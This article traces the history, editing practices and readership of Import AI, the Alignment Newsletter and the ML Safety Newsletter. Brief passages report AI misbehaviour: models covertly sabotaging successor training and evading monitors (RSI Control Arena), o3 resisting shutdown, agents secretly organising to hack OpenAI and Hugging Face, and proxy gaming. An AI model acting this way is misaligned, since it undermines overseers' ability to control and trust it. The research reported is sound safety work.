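# Newsletters that select AI safety research from arXiv: Import AI, the Alignment Newsletter and the ML Safety Newsletter

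## arXiv and Import AI, 2016 to 2026

Import AI, the Alignment Newsletter and the ML Safety Newsletter are email newsletters that select and summarise research papers on artificial intelligence (AI). Jack Clark, a technology reporter, started Import AI in 2016. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, started the ML Safety Newsletter in 2021. All three serve readers who care about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and about alignment, the part of that effort that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend. Import AI also covers many other topics.

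Most of the papers come from arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991 and that Cornell University ran when these newsletters began. Its papers are preprints, which researchers release before or without peer review. Moderators check that a submission looks like scholarly work and is in the right subject category. They do not check proofs or rerun experiments, so a paper's presence on arXiv is not evidence that its claims are correct. In September 2016, Clark (2016) wrote in *Import AI* about a paper on "Stacked Auto Regression Machines" whose results had excited researchers. Its authors had since withdrawn it, and one said they had left out key evidence.

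Researchers posted about 113,000 papers in all subjects to arXiv in 2016 and about 141,000 in 2018, according to arXiv's totals. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who built a search tool called Arxiv Sanity, counted almost 2,000 papers posted in March 2017 in six categories that cover machine learning, or about 65 a day. Tools like his helped people search the papers. The editor of a digest also chooses which papers to include, leaves out most of them, summarizes the rest in a few paragraphs and sometimes tells readers how to interpret them.

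Editors can measure the use of an emailed digest by its open rate, the share of subscribers who open an issue, and its click-through rate, the share who follow at least one link. Open rates are rough because mailing software usually counts an open when a tiny hidden image loads, and some mail programs block images while others load them automatically. Click-through rates don't measure whether subscribers read a paper after reaching its page.

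### From Bloomberg to issue 482

Clark studied English literature and creative writing, then covered data centres and supercomputers for The Register, a British technology site. He moved to Bloomberg in 2014. According to *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026), a profile on the Chinese business site Huxiu, while at Bloomberg he printed out many AI papers, charted the results, and noticed that quite different abilities were improving along similar exponential curves. On 2 August 2016 he told a colleague that he had left Bloomberg to spend a few months studying AI, which he thought mattered more than anything else.

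The first issue of Import AI had gone out the day before. Clark (2016) gave most subjects two or three sentences. These included a new way to train image generators, gender bias in the numerical representations of words, a technique that shortened training time, and a Twitter account that put smiles on old portraits. The only mention of safety research was a joke about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the control of superintelligent machines. Clark wrote that it had accomplished a lot that year and that its greatest achievement was inventing the term "Vingean Reflection". The issue contained no fiction and no closing argument about what a paper meant.

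Three issues later, Clark announced in *Import AI* that he was joining OpenAI, then less than a year old, as strategy and communications director. He said his job would be to explain AI to journalists, researchers and regulators, and that he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director. In December 2020, he and six others, including Dario Amodei, announced that they were leaving after a dispute with OpenAI's management over how openly to release models. They later founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

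Clark kept publishing the newsletter through each change of employer. Issue 476 came out on Monday 12 October 2026, the 533rd Monday since the launch, so he had published in about nine weeks out of ten for a decade. Issue 482 followed later that autumn.

Import AI's readership has grown about tenfold since 2018, if the biographies that accompany Clark's public appearances are right. One that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) posted for a hearing in April 2018 puts the audience at "more than ten thousand experts around the world". The figure most people repeat, 70,000 readers a week, comes from *About*, the undated biographical page of Clark's own site. The page lists two of his appointments as having ended in 2024, so the figure cannot be much older than that. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, lists a newer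 job title and more than 100,000 weekly readers.

Speakers normally supply such biographies themselves, and none of the three defines "reader". If the figures are subscriber totals, the number of people who open a given issue is lower, perhaps by half or more. No survey supports the word "experts" in the 2018 version. Growth on this scale is still plausible for a free AI newsletter over those years.

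### One item taken apart

By 2026 Clark had a fixed way of presenting a paper. In October, Clark (2026) opened *Import AI 476* with Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark, or standard test for comparing AI models. The companies Elorian and Scale AI built it to measure whether a model grasps what a picture implies but doesn't show.

The headline says that AI models lack intuitive visual reasoning. A line in italics below it names the benchmark and repeats that it exposes shortcomings in current systems. Clark then describes the test, which has 522 questions about 288 images and 234 video clips. One question is whether more books would fit in the bookcase shown, and another is whether the chains on horses pulling a plough carry its weight. Clark lists four kinds of question: what happened before or will happen next, what fits or lies within reach, what people in the scene intend, and what pattern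 or rule the scene follows.

Clark then gives the pass@1 scores, the percentage of questions answered correctly at the first attempt. People score 93.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the models, scores 53.6, and two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.3-flash and Kimi K3, score 26.8 and 25.5. Clark also reports the makers' finding that the model missed a detail that decided the answer in 21% of the failures and misidentified an object, a person or a role in 20%.

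The item up to this point is a short and fairly neutral summary. In the next paragraph, labelled "Why this matters", Clark makes his own argument. Many people have claimed that real visual reasoning will need a different kind of AI, one that builds an explicit model of space and reasons with it. Clark finds it more interesting that general-purpose language models do as well as they do, and he takes their scores as some evidence against that claim. The item ends with links to the company's announcement and the paper.

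Clark reports a weakness in the headline but argues for a strength in the last paragraph. A score of 53.6 fits both readings, and readers can't choose between them because Clark leaves out the scores of random guessing and earlier models. He also credits Claude along with GPT in that paragraph without giving Claude's score. These omissions don't make the summary a bad one, since readers can check its facts through the links and the label shows where the opinion begins. Shah, who similarly separated summary from opinion in his own newsletter, thought the opinions explained Import AI's success.

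Many issues end with a very short science fiction story under the heading "Tech Tales". The story in *Import AI 482* is written as a memoir from 2033, when the law forbids machines to use their own inventions until people can explain them. The narrator walks through an enormous building, built to teach human experts how one such invention works, and begins to suspect that it is also teaching them to think like the machines. Below the story, Clark lists what prompted it, including the year's flood of machine-written mathematics, which people may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding than the machines spent producing it.

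### What gets in

In *The Mind at the Frontier*, published in Jacob's Research Journal, a reader roughly counted the subjects of 50 consecutive issues of Import AI, numbers 403 to 452, covering March 2025 to April 2026. Cybersecurity and other dual-use research (work that serves attackers as well as defenders) came up in 24 issues. Decentralised training, in which developers train one model on computers in many places, came up in 15, as did Chinese AI. AI systems that help to build AI systems came up in 14.

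One reader coded the issues by theme, and the post gives no rules for deciding when a theme is present. An issue can also count towards several themes, so a passing mention may count as much as a lead item. The post describes cybersecurity as appearing nearly every week, but in its chart the theme appears in only 24 of 50 issues. The issues do match the post's general picture of a newsletter preoccupied with what AI can now do and who can do it.

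Issue 482 covers a test of how well AI can speed up software on Huawei chips, a test of whether AI agents admit uncertainty about laboratory measurements, a start-up that wants many small specialised models instead of a few very large ones, and a set of images for helping drones spot other drones. Issue 480 covers a proof in quantum computing, a glove that records how hands grip things, a plan to bootstrap industry on the moon, and the training of one model across two continents. None of the eight items is mainly about alignment. Five are based on arXiv papers, one of them ten years old, and three on company announcements, although Clark writes at the top of both issues that the newsletter "runs on arXiv" along with coffee and feedback.

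Import AI does cover alignment research. Issue 481 describes RSI Control Arena, in which Scale AI gave models a harmless task in training their own successor and a secret one, such as planting a bias or copying files. The models succeeded at the secret task in 135 of 374 attempts (36%), and the monitoring software missed some cases. Jacob's Research Journal highlights other examples from earlier issues. In issue 414, Clark covered a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 tried to prevent its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, and he remarked that researchers had long predicted such behaviour in theory.

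Clark's concern with safety shows at least as much in how he reads capability papers. Meta's Tactus glove, covered in *Import AI 480*, collects data for teaching robots to handle objects. Clark imagines a rogue AI that pays people to wear such gloves so that it can direct their hands and learn from them. He adds that he has found it useful to ask of any paper how an AI would use it, much as one might ask how an intelligence agency would. That habit helps a policy-minded reader see why a glove could matter, but one or two relevant items a month would be too few for an alignment researcher who wanted to keep up with new work.

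### Legibility, and who provides it

Clark is writing for a different reader. On his own site he says the greatest challenge of the century is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to large numbers of people. He argues that only a few specialists know what is coming, and that once everyone else does too, society will build the institutions it needs to stay stable. He presents Import AI on its Substack page as his attempt to help with this. The page also offers paying subscribers early access to some essays, some of which he plans to release to everyone later.

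Some evidence suggests that the newsletter's information reaches a wider audience. A news article about one paper links to Clark's site and credits him with first flagging the paper in the newsletter while he was policy director at OpenAI. In an October 2026 lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, he told economists and officials that the "singularity", a period in which machines advance science faster than people can follow, had begun. Clark (2026) introduced the text of the lecture in *Import AI 477* and said that such speeches draw heavily on the newsletter. Neither case shows that institutions respond as his theory requires, and in the second Clark delivered the information himself.

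His position also creates a conflict of interest. He decides which research 70,000 or 100,000 people hear about, and he helped to found one of the companies that produce it. Forbes put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026. He has reasons to dwell on good results for Claude and on bad news about competitors. He also gains, less directly, from a general belief that AI is advancing very fast, since that belief draws investors and strengthens the case for the rules his company favours.

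The issues contain evidence both for and against the suspicion that Clark favours Anthropic. The lead item of number 480 is the quantum computing proof, which a start-up obtained by running an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic's name appears only in a quotation from the start-up, and Clark does not remind readers there that he co-founded Anthropic. But the proof settled a conjecture that had been open since 2008 and was verified step by step by computer, so it would have deserved a place in any digest. In August 2026 Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, wrote at length about an incident in which hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, had secretly organised themselves and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He called their behaviour very scary. Outside investigators had already reported on the incident. The same issue, however, invited readers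 to an event through a registration page on Anthropic's account. The evidence against favouritism includes his summary of RSI Control Arena, which ranks Claude Opus 5 with Grok 4.6 as the most successful saboteurs, each planting its secret task in about half of its runs. It also includes the item on visual reasoning, in which OpenAI's model gets the top score.

Clark addresses this conflict in the introduction to issue 477, where he describes himself as a narrator of events in AI, one of the people causing them, and a translator between communities. He says he takes the responsibility seriously and tries to be "clear about my own culpability", an effort he calls a permanent work in progress. The account is frank, but he still chooses the items alone, and readers of other issues cannot learn from this general admission which products are his company's.

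The sharpest public attack came a year earlier, after Clark (2025) published a speech, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in *Import AI 431* on 13 October 2025. He wrote that developers are growing very powerful systems they do not fully understand. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was accusing the company of bending regulation to its own advantage by frightening the government into rules that smaller competitors could not afford to meet. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the White House supported, and had then endorsed a major AI bill in California. Axios asked whether Anthropic could profess fear while spending billions to advance AI, and whether Sacks, who came from Silicon Valley money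 himself, was in a position to complain. Clark called the attack "perplexing", as The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks made the same charge against Amodei in August 2026.

Reed Albergotti (2025), technology editor of the news site Semafor, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". After years of weighing corporate claims, he thought the two camps sincerely disagree about what the technology is. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks their sincerity makes matters worse, because a company that fears AI and builds it anyway gives everyone else permission to build it.

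Shapira's point matters for the newsletter because sincerity does little to prevent bias in selection. An editor who truly believes that AI is accelerating will find papers that show acceleration more striking than those that don't, even if he never thinks about his shares. Sacks, Albergotti and Shapira all argue about Anthropic's motives and conduct. To test the newsletter itself, someone would have to compare the papers Clark picked with those he passed over, or at least count how often he reports good and bad results for each company's models. The tally in Jacob's Research Journal sorts issues by theme, so it doesn't show whether his selection is biased.

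Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI tools, tends to ignore grand predictions from AI companies that are raising money and lobbying on policy. But he wrote that he takes Clark more seriously than many other sources because of Clark's "excellent long-running newsletter". Clark earned that trust through years of summaries that readers could check against the papers, and Anthropic benefits from it whenever he speaks for the company.

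## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

Rohin Shah wrote for technical alignment researchers, a much narrower readership than Clark's. His newsletter grew out of a seminar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), his research group at Berkeley. Someone suggested that members take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah already collected and summarised papers for his own notes, so he offered to do the whole job. According to *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he tested the newsletter on his colleagues for a little under two months. By the fourth internal issue he realised he couldn't summarise every link he found and began sending some without summaries.

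He took this long because he saw people's willingness to try something new as a resource shared by the whole field. He argued that if several alignment newsletters had already started and then stopped, readers would have expected his to do the same. He also committed to at least six months of issues if other people found them valuable. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018, to Shah and one test recipient.

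### How Shah made an issue

Shah found papers and articles through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, Karpathy's search tool. Arxiv Sanity was Shah's main source of academic work, but by the spring of 2019 it had almost stopped working for him, and he didn't know why. He was seeing more and more controversy on Twitter, although he tried not to click on it. He needed only about five minutes to decide whether a piece belonged in the newsletter, but reading and summarising it took far longer.

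Every piece went into a spreadsheet. Shah wrote a script that turned the new rows into an email and caught mistakes, such as an entry with an opinion but no summary. He told readers to think of him as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet who "incidentally also sends out a changelog" every week. He suggested that they search the spreadsheet whenever they found an interesting paper and read his summary before deciding whether to read the paper.

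Issues opened with highlights, followed by entries under headings such as technical alignment, other progress in AI, and news. Shah highlighted pieces he thought most technical alignment researchers would find useful to read. An excellent paper full of practical tips for training models on human feedback could be left out of the highlights, because many of those researchers don't train models that way.

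Most entries had a summary, and many also had an opinion. Shah explained in 2021 that the summary contained only statements the paper's authors would agree with. The opinion gave his own views, whether or not the authors shared them. He usually left claims he thought were wrong out of the summary, but if one was central to the paper, he included it and normally disagreed with it in the opinion. He often let authors comment on both parts before publication.

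"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a list of problems for machine learning researchers to work on, was the first highlight of issue 167, in the autumn of 2021. Dan Hendrycks, one of its four authors, wrote the entry. He had been contributing to the newsletter since 2018 and had just started one of his own. His summary gives the paper's purpose in one sentence and describes each of its four groups of problems in one line. His opinion is many times longer. In it he tells alignment researchers that the paper avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and barely hints at existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, because such language would put off the people he wanted to recruit. He then explains how each problem relates to that danger.

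Only someone on the project could have written that opinion, and it is more candid than the paper. But it lacks what Shah valued most in opinions, the view of a researcher who didn't do the work. He had argued in the 2019 retrospective that readers need this view because people write papers about ideas they already think important. He worried that his coverage of his own posts lacked it too, and saw no easy solution. In issue 149 he summarised a paper he had co-written, told readers so, and gave no opinion.

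### No strong criticism

Shah decided at the start not to strongly criticise any research in the public newsletter. He thought his criticisms were often too harsh or based on a misunderstanding. If he disliked a paper, he thought there was about a 90% chance that he would like it more after talking to its authors, who know more about why their approach might work than they write in the paper. He also did not want to alienate people, and he feared that a newsletter most of the field read would make everyone think alike.

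The 90% is Shah's prediction, not a count of conversations. His opinion could also rise for a bad reason, since authors advocate for their own work. But the prediction did give him some reason for caution, because he was judging several papers a week, mostly without speaking to their authors.

Shah admitted that the rule had drawbacks. Because he wasn't saying everything he believed, he was more likely to give a false impression by accident. Disagreement is also one of the main ways a field makes progress, though he thought people could argue in person, by email, or on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, instead. He also suspected that the newsletter would have had more readers if it had included more disputes.

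Shah put his strong critiques in a private version for CHAI, and the script removed them from the public one. Public subscribers therefore could not tell whether a mild opinion meant that he liked the paper or was holding back. One reader thought the rule sensible but said it made him less likely to comment, because he rarely felt an urgent need to correct anything.

### The argument about cascades

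The fear of uniform thinking was about information cascades, in which a belief spreads because people take one another's agreement as evidence, even though they all got the belief from the same source. If an issue of the newsletter contained a mistaken claim and most alignment researchers believed it, each would see that the others agreed and become more confident, although nobody had checked the claim independently.

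Shah was "not too worried". He thought the newsletter contained so much that no single idea was likely to spread through it, except the big ideas he repeated often. His best example was his opposition to the approach to AI safety associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligent machines. But that approach was still common among researchers after he had been publishing his opinions for a year. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a whole outlook just because their colleagues had, though he thought they might give it too much weight.

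Shah asked readers whether he was underestimating the risk. One replied that it was very low because the format makes it obvious which opinions are Shah's. The reader added that wide agreement is sometimes healthy. If nothing in the newsletter ever became accepted, either the field would be failing to settle questions or the newsletter would be leaving out the ideas that could settle them. Shah answered that the danger lay in the cases where he was wrong. He said that journalists also sign their work, and people still believe them uncritically. He was thinking mainly of researchers who read his opinions on subfields other than their own. He agreed that people in this field are unusually alert to cascades, which he gave as his main reason for not worrying more.

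Another reader thought the newsletter was becoming a clearinghouse for academic alignment research and was perhaps many subscribers' main source of it. Shah accepted that, among safety researchers, it strongly amplified whatever it covered. His own example is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because researchers already had firm views on Bostrom and Yudkowsky and would notice an attack on them. A cascade would more easily start from a modest claim about an unfamiliar subfield, where few readers could spot an error and nobody would think to check whether opinions had changed.

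The first reader suggested that two contributors write different opinions on the same paper, which would "kill the cascade dead" for that paper. This required several active writers, which the newsletter lacked for most of its run.

### Who read it

The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019. It usually gained between 0 and 25 a week, but seven weeks brought in 520 of the 887 who joined during the first year. The initial announcement accounted for the first two of these jumps. The largest later jump came after Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted a list of his favourite newsletters in July 2018. It added 112 subscribers and raised the total by more than a quarter.

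Shah didn't know who most of the subscribers were. He thought AI safety had only 100 or 200 technical and policy researchers in total. One reader tried to explain the rest using a survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The reader guessed that there were about 10,000 effective altruists, that about 2,000 of them considered AI risk a priority, and that half of those might be thinking of a career in it. That gives 1,000 people, close to the number of subscribers, but it is the product of several guesses. Shah found the estimate roughly plausible, though his own experience suggested that 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field.

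He also picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He had met eight of them and heard of two more. He sorted the 25 as follows:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
| Not easily found | 5 |
| People in the existential risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
| Others interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concern about existential risk | 2 |
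| People involved with AI start-ups | 2 |

Six in 25 would mean that about 210 of the 889 subscribers were researchers from outside the field, though with so small a sample the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 390. Even 100 would be a substantial outside audience for a newsletter full of unexplained jargon. Shah wondered whether it was easier to follow than he thought, whether people used it only to find papers, or whether it gave them an illusion of understanding. He also suggested that some enjoyed feeling part of an elite who knew the jargon. A second-year college student replied that this last explanation "might be me at this point", but said that looking up the unfamiliar parts was building a useful store of knowledge.

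The newsletter grew from 889 subscribers in 2019 to 2,443 in April 2021, without any push for publicity. Although the open rate fell from just over 50% to about 39%, the number of people who opened an issue rose from about 450 to 950. The number who clicked a link did not grow, because the click-through rate fell from between 10% and 15% of subscribers (89 to 133 people an issue) to 4% (about 98 people). Among people who opened an issue, the share who followed a link fell from between 20% and 30% to about 10%.

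Shah had several explanations. The keenest readers had probably subscribed first, and some of them had since lost interest without unsubscribing. Each issue now had fewer items that might interest a reader. His summaries also explained more, so people had less need to open the paper. The totals can't separate these causes, so they don't show whether readers were losing interest or saving time because the summaries were enough. The measurements were also unreliable. Early in the pandemic, the open rate switched between below 20% and above 40% from issue to issue, with nothing in between, and Shah didn't know why. The figures also leave out people who read the newsletter on the Alignment Forum, Twitter or LessWrong, a discussion forum where many alignment researchers post.

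### Fifteen hours an issue

In the first year Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue, or 700 to 800 hours in all. He would have read and summarised many of the papers anyway, so he estimated that the newsletter took an extra 300 to 400 hours. That was about as long as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers, blog posts and talks.

Shah was far less sure what his hours on the newsletter achieved. His main aim was to help technical researchers follow work outside their own subfields. The newsletter also helped newcomers learn without a mentor, and it gave Shah and CHAI a good reputation. He was fairly confident only of the reputation, which he said would not have justified the time. People in the field thanked him often enough that he believed they were getting something more, but he thought there was a real chance he would change his mind if he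 knew exactly what it was.

Readers gave Shah little help with this. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, readers commented on the content about once every three or four weeks. His *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), a running list of the issues on LessWrong, shows no comments under 34 of the first 52.

A 2021 survey of the newsletter's mailing list, which had more than 2,400 people, received 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate. Respondents rated the newsletter 4.47 out of 5 overall, the regular summaries 4.27 and the opinions 3.95, although Shah had earlier said the opinions were probably its key feature. Most of those who described its value said it helped them keep up with the field, especially with work that didn't appear on the Alignment Forum. These answers fit Shah's main aim, but people who work in the field were more likely to respond, and people who liked the newsletter presumably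 were too.

### More explanation, less coverage

The newsletter came out only every other week in the summer of 2019. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, published that August, Shah (2019) reported a backlog of more than 100 articles that he would probably want to send out. He sought contributors because more research was appearing, he had other work that seemed more important, and he no longer learned as much from reading papers. He had also become worse at reading a post from its author's perspective as he developed his own views, and he hoped that more writers would reflect a wider range of opinion.

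Shah asked for people likely to write at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month, and said he might be able to pay them. Applicants had to submit a sample summary and opinion. By late September the newsletter had eight active summarisers, all of whom could choose to be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Georg Arndt took over publishing it.

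The six new writers were easier to train than Shah had expected. Most wrote a fair number of good summaries, and the newsletter returned to a weekly schedule. By April 2021, more than half of the nine people who could contribute had stopped, and the others wrote only occasionally. Shah was again writing most of the newsletter. He considered the recruitment a success but chose not to repeat it because he now wanted a different kind of newsletter.

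Many summaries in the early issues were advertisements, which gave a paper's problem and results so that readers could decide whether to open it. Over time Shah wrote more explanations, which also taught the idea that made the results possible. He devoted some whole issues to a single subject, such as a long report that used comparisons with the human brain to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Survey respondents rated these long summaries lowest, at 3.88, which surprised him because people had often praised them unprompted.

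Issue 173 has a good example of an explanation that subscribers could follow without clicking on anything. It covers a paper about training language models. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model or train a smaller one on more data. The best model size and the best amount of data each grow as a power of the computation available. Because training takes computation roughly proportional to size times data, the two exponents must add up to 1. The paper estimated both at about 0.5, so with ten times the computation, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times as large (roughly the square root of 10) on 3.2 times as much data. Earlier researchers had estimated 0.74 for size and 0.26 for data, which would make the model 5.5 times as large with only 1.8 times as much data. Shah tells readers where they can skip the mathematics. In his opinion section, he adds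 that the finding should make most people expect powerful AI sooner, but that it could have the opposite effect on forecasts that start from the size of model required.

Longer explanations left room for fewer papers, and Shah became choosier. He told readers in 2021 that he selected articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, which had settled soon after the first year. He said other researchers would probably pick quite different articles. He also favoured new ideas, so he would seldom include a study that only replicated an earlier experiment.

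He warned readers not to treat selection as an evaluation of anyone's work. He wrote that this would be a mistake even for a reader who deferred to him completely, because he often misjudged how important a paper was by his own standards. He also selected papers based on what other researchers would benefit from knowing, and steady progress on a familiar problem could matter a great deal to the world without being news to them.

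The warning was honest but hard for readers to act on, because they could disagree with Shah's opinions but couldn't see which papers he had passed over. Someone who relied on the newsletter for subfields other than their own would get his picture of the field even if they disagreed with every opinion in it. In 2019 he had looked for contributors to counter this. By 2021 he was content with a newsletter about his own views, though he said it had become a poorer guide to the field as a whole.

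### The last two issues

Shah had joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by 2021. Early in 2022 the newsletter stopped appearing for several months. It still had more than 2,600 subscribers that May, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry.

He returned with issue 172 of the Alignment Newsletter, titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!" He wrote that he had been very busy, but had also been a bit tired of writing the newsletter and had lacked motivation. He intended to resume but would not promise an issue every week. The issue contained no research summaries, only job advertisements, prizes and a survey whose deadlines had not yet passed. Robert Miles, who recorded the audio edition, released his reading, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), on 5 July.

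Issue 173 followed on 21 July, according to the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* listing. It was titled "Recent language model results from DeepMind", and both of its highlights were papers from DeepMind, Shah's employer. Shah's list on LessWrong ends with that issue and has no farewell post or later explanation.

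## The ML Safety Newsletter, 2021 to 2026

Dan Hendrycks started the ML Safety Newsletter in October 2021, before Shah sent out his last issue in July 2022. Hendrycks was then a researcher at Berkeley and had summarised papers on robustness for Shah. He opened the first issue, *ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, by calling the newsletter part of a larger effort at community building. He planned to publish monthly and to cover empirical research, meaning experiments on real models rather than arguments about future ones. He wanted the newsletter to be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community".

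Shah wrote for people who already knew the arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, while Hendrycks wanted readers who had never considered those arguments or had dismissed them. He explained his strategy that autumn in Shah's own newsletter, in his opinion on "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". He thought safety needed thousands of researchers, and he wanted more than a third of the machine learning community to work on it. In his view, safe systems would require many small improvements, more than a few dedicated people could produce. He also expected a large community to make safety methods cheaper, so developers would be more willing to adopt them.

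He planned to recruit these people by offering them interesting problems and trying to make safety research prestigious. He did not expect philosophy to recruit them. He thought that research only about artificial general intelligence would not attract enough of them in time, and that researchers who ignored the risks of existing systems were unlikely to work on stranger ones. He also told the alignment community to stop being territorial and to welcome able people who don't post on internet forums or belong to the effective altruism movement.

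The strategy works only if the problems that interest ordinary researchers are early versions of the ones that could lead to catastrophe. If they aren't, the field could grow very large without getting much closer to preventing catastrophe.

### One field, four headings

Hendrycks sorted the papers in his newsletter under four headings from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). Robustness is the ability to withstand attackers and unusual events. For instance, a self-driving car has to recognise a tilted stop sign and ignore one printed on a shirt. Monitoring means detecting misuse, knowing when to trust a model's predictions, and finding hidden functions in the model. For example, someone might secretly train a face-recognition system to admit an intruder who wears a particular piece of jewellery. Alignment means building models that represent and safely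 pursue human values, which are hard to specify. External safety means using machine learning against dangers in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks and bad decisions in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues renamed it systemic safety in a later version of the paper.

None of these descriptions requires a reader to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. The table sets them beside the purposes that Hendrycks gave Shah's readers:

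| Heading | For machine learning researchers | For Shah's readers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attackers and rare events | Stop powerful systems from exploiting flaws in the measures that guide them |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, unreliable predictions and hidden functions | Detect engineered microorganisms and deceptive or rogue AI systems |
| Alignment | Pursue human values that are hard to specify | Avoid locking in bad values or spreading a moral catastrophe across the cosmos |
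| External safety | Defend against cyberattacks and improve decisions | Keep powerful models from spreading, and govern them well in a crisis |

Hendrycks was open about having two versions, and he published the second where anyone could read it, including the researchers he hoped to recruit. He also argued on technical grounds that one body of work could serve both purposes. He pointed out that researchers had long ago built programs that recognise typical handwritten digits, but still had none that reliably recognised atypical ones. He doubted that even systems with superhuman abilities would automatically be reliable.

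### The first issue

The first issue mainly covered papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. Hendrycks gave three papers a paragraph or two each and mentioned others in twelve one-line entries.

Hendrycks began with a paper on robustness in Vision Transformers, a type of image-recognition model. The paper's method gives the model a second description of each image, made of codes from a fixed vocabulary, alongside the usual numerical one. The researchers trained the model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on ImageNet-Rendition, which shows similar things as cartoons, origami, paintings and toys. Accuracy rose from 33.0% to 44.8%. Hendrycks wrote that it was unclear why the method worked so well.

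Hendrycks put TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, under monitoring. Training models only to predict the next word encourages them to repeat these misconceptions, because people often write them down. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did 17% worse than a model with 125 million. Hendrycks concluded that simply training more capable models might make the problem worse.

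The alignment paper was about proxy gaming, in which a model scores well on a rough measure of what people want while doing worse at what they actually want. The researchers found it in a traffic simulation, a simulated response to COVID, an Atari game and a simulated blood glucose controller. Larger networks could exploit the measure more aggressively. The researchers tried to identify such models with anomaly detection, which the four-part scheme places under monitoring.

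A computer vision researcher could have written the first of these papers without thinking of it as safety work. The same is true of many of the one-line entries, which included a detector for unusual inputs, a defence against patterns that fool image classifiers, and a study of security flaws in code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. By including such papers in a safety newsletter, Hendrycks showed their authors that they were already doing safety research. He kept his comments brief and mixed them into the summaries, whereas Shah kept his opinions separate.

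The vision paper fits the scheme least well. Hendrycks and colleagues said they focused on problems that greater capability makes worse, or that were likely to become harder during the 2020s. Larger models did worse on TruthfulQA and showed more proxy gaming. But according to Hendrycks in the newsletter, Vision Transformers handled unfamiliar inputs better than the older design as they grew. Ordinary progress might therefore have solved at least part of the problem. His paper's answer was that systems trained on enormous amounts of data still failed on rare events, as the makers of self-driving cars had discovered.

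Three years later, researchers at his own organisation gave a stronger reason for doubt. They found that scores on most tests of language models, including safety tests, correlate closely with general ability and with the computation used in training. Much "safety" work was therefore not measuring anything separate from capability, according to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). The study did not cover image classifiers, but readers of the newsletter's robustness section had the same problem, because they couldn't tell from the heading alone whether a method made models safer or just better.

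### From Hendrycks to the Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks posted the second issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, *Adversarial Training*, on LessWrong as Dan H on 9 December 2021. He dropped the word "monthly" from the opening line, which still began "I am writing". By issue 8 the line began "CAIS is writing", referring to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Hendrycks directs.

In issue 9 of the ML Safety Newsletter, published in spring 2023, CAIS replaced "palatable" with "accessible". The same issue covered a paper arguing that natural selection favours AI systems over humans, and that humanity could therefore lose control of its future. CAIS described the paper as a new way to think about existential risks. Hendrycks, who started the newsletter, had kept such language out of "Unsolved Problems" eighteen months earlier, though both were meant for the same readers.

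In issue 9, CAIS announced a second publication, the AI Safety Newsletter, which would appear more often, cover more than technical papers and address a broader audience. Its first issue had come out on 10 April 2023, and three more followed by 2 May, according to a list of posts from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023). The new newsletter covers companies, laws and politics as well as research, and CAIS tells readers they need no technical background. CAIS now recommends the ML Safety Newsletter "for highly technical safety news".

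Alice Blair later took over much of the work on the ML Safety Newsletter. Blair's LessWrong profile reads "I write the ML Safety Newsletter", and Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists Blair and Hendrycks as the publication's authors. Blair has also co-written some issues of the AI Safety Newsletter.

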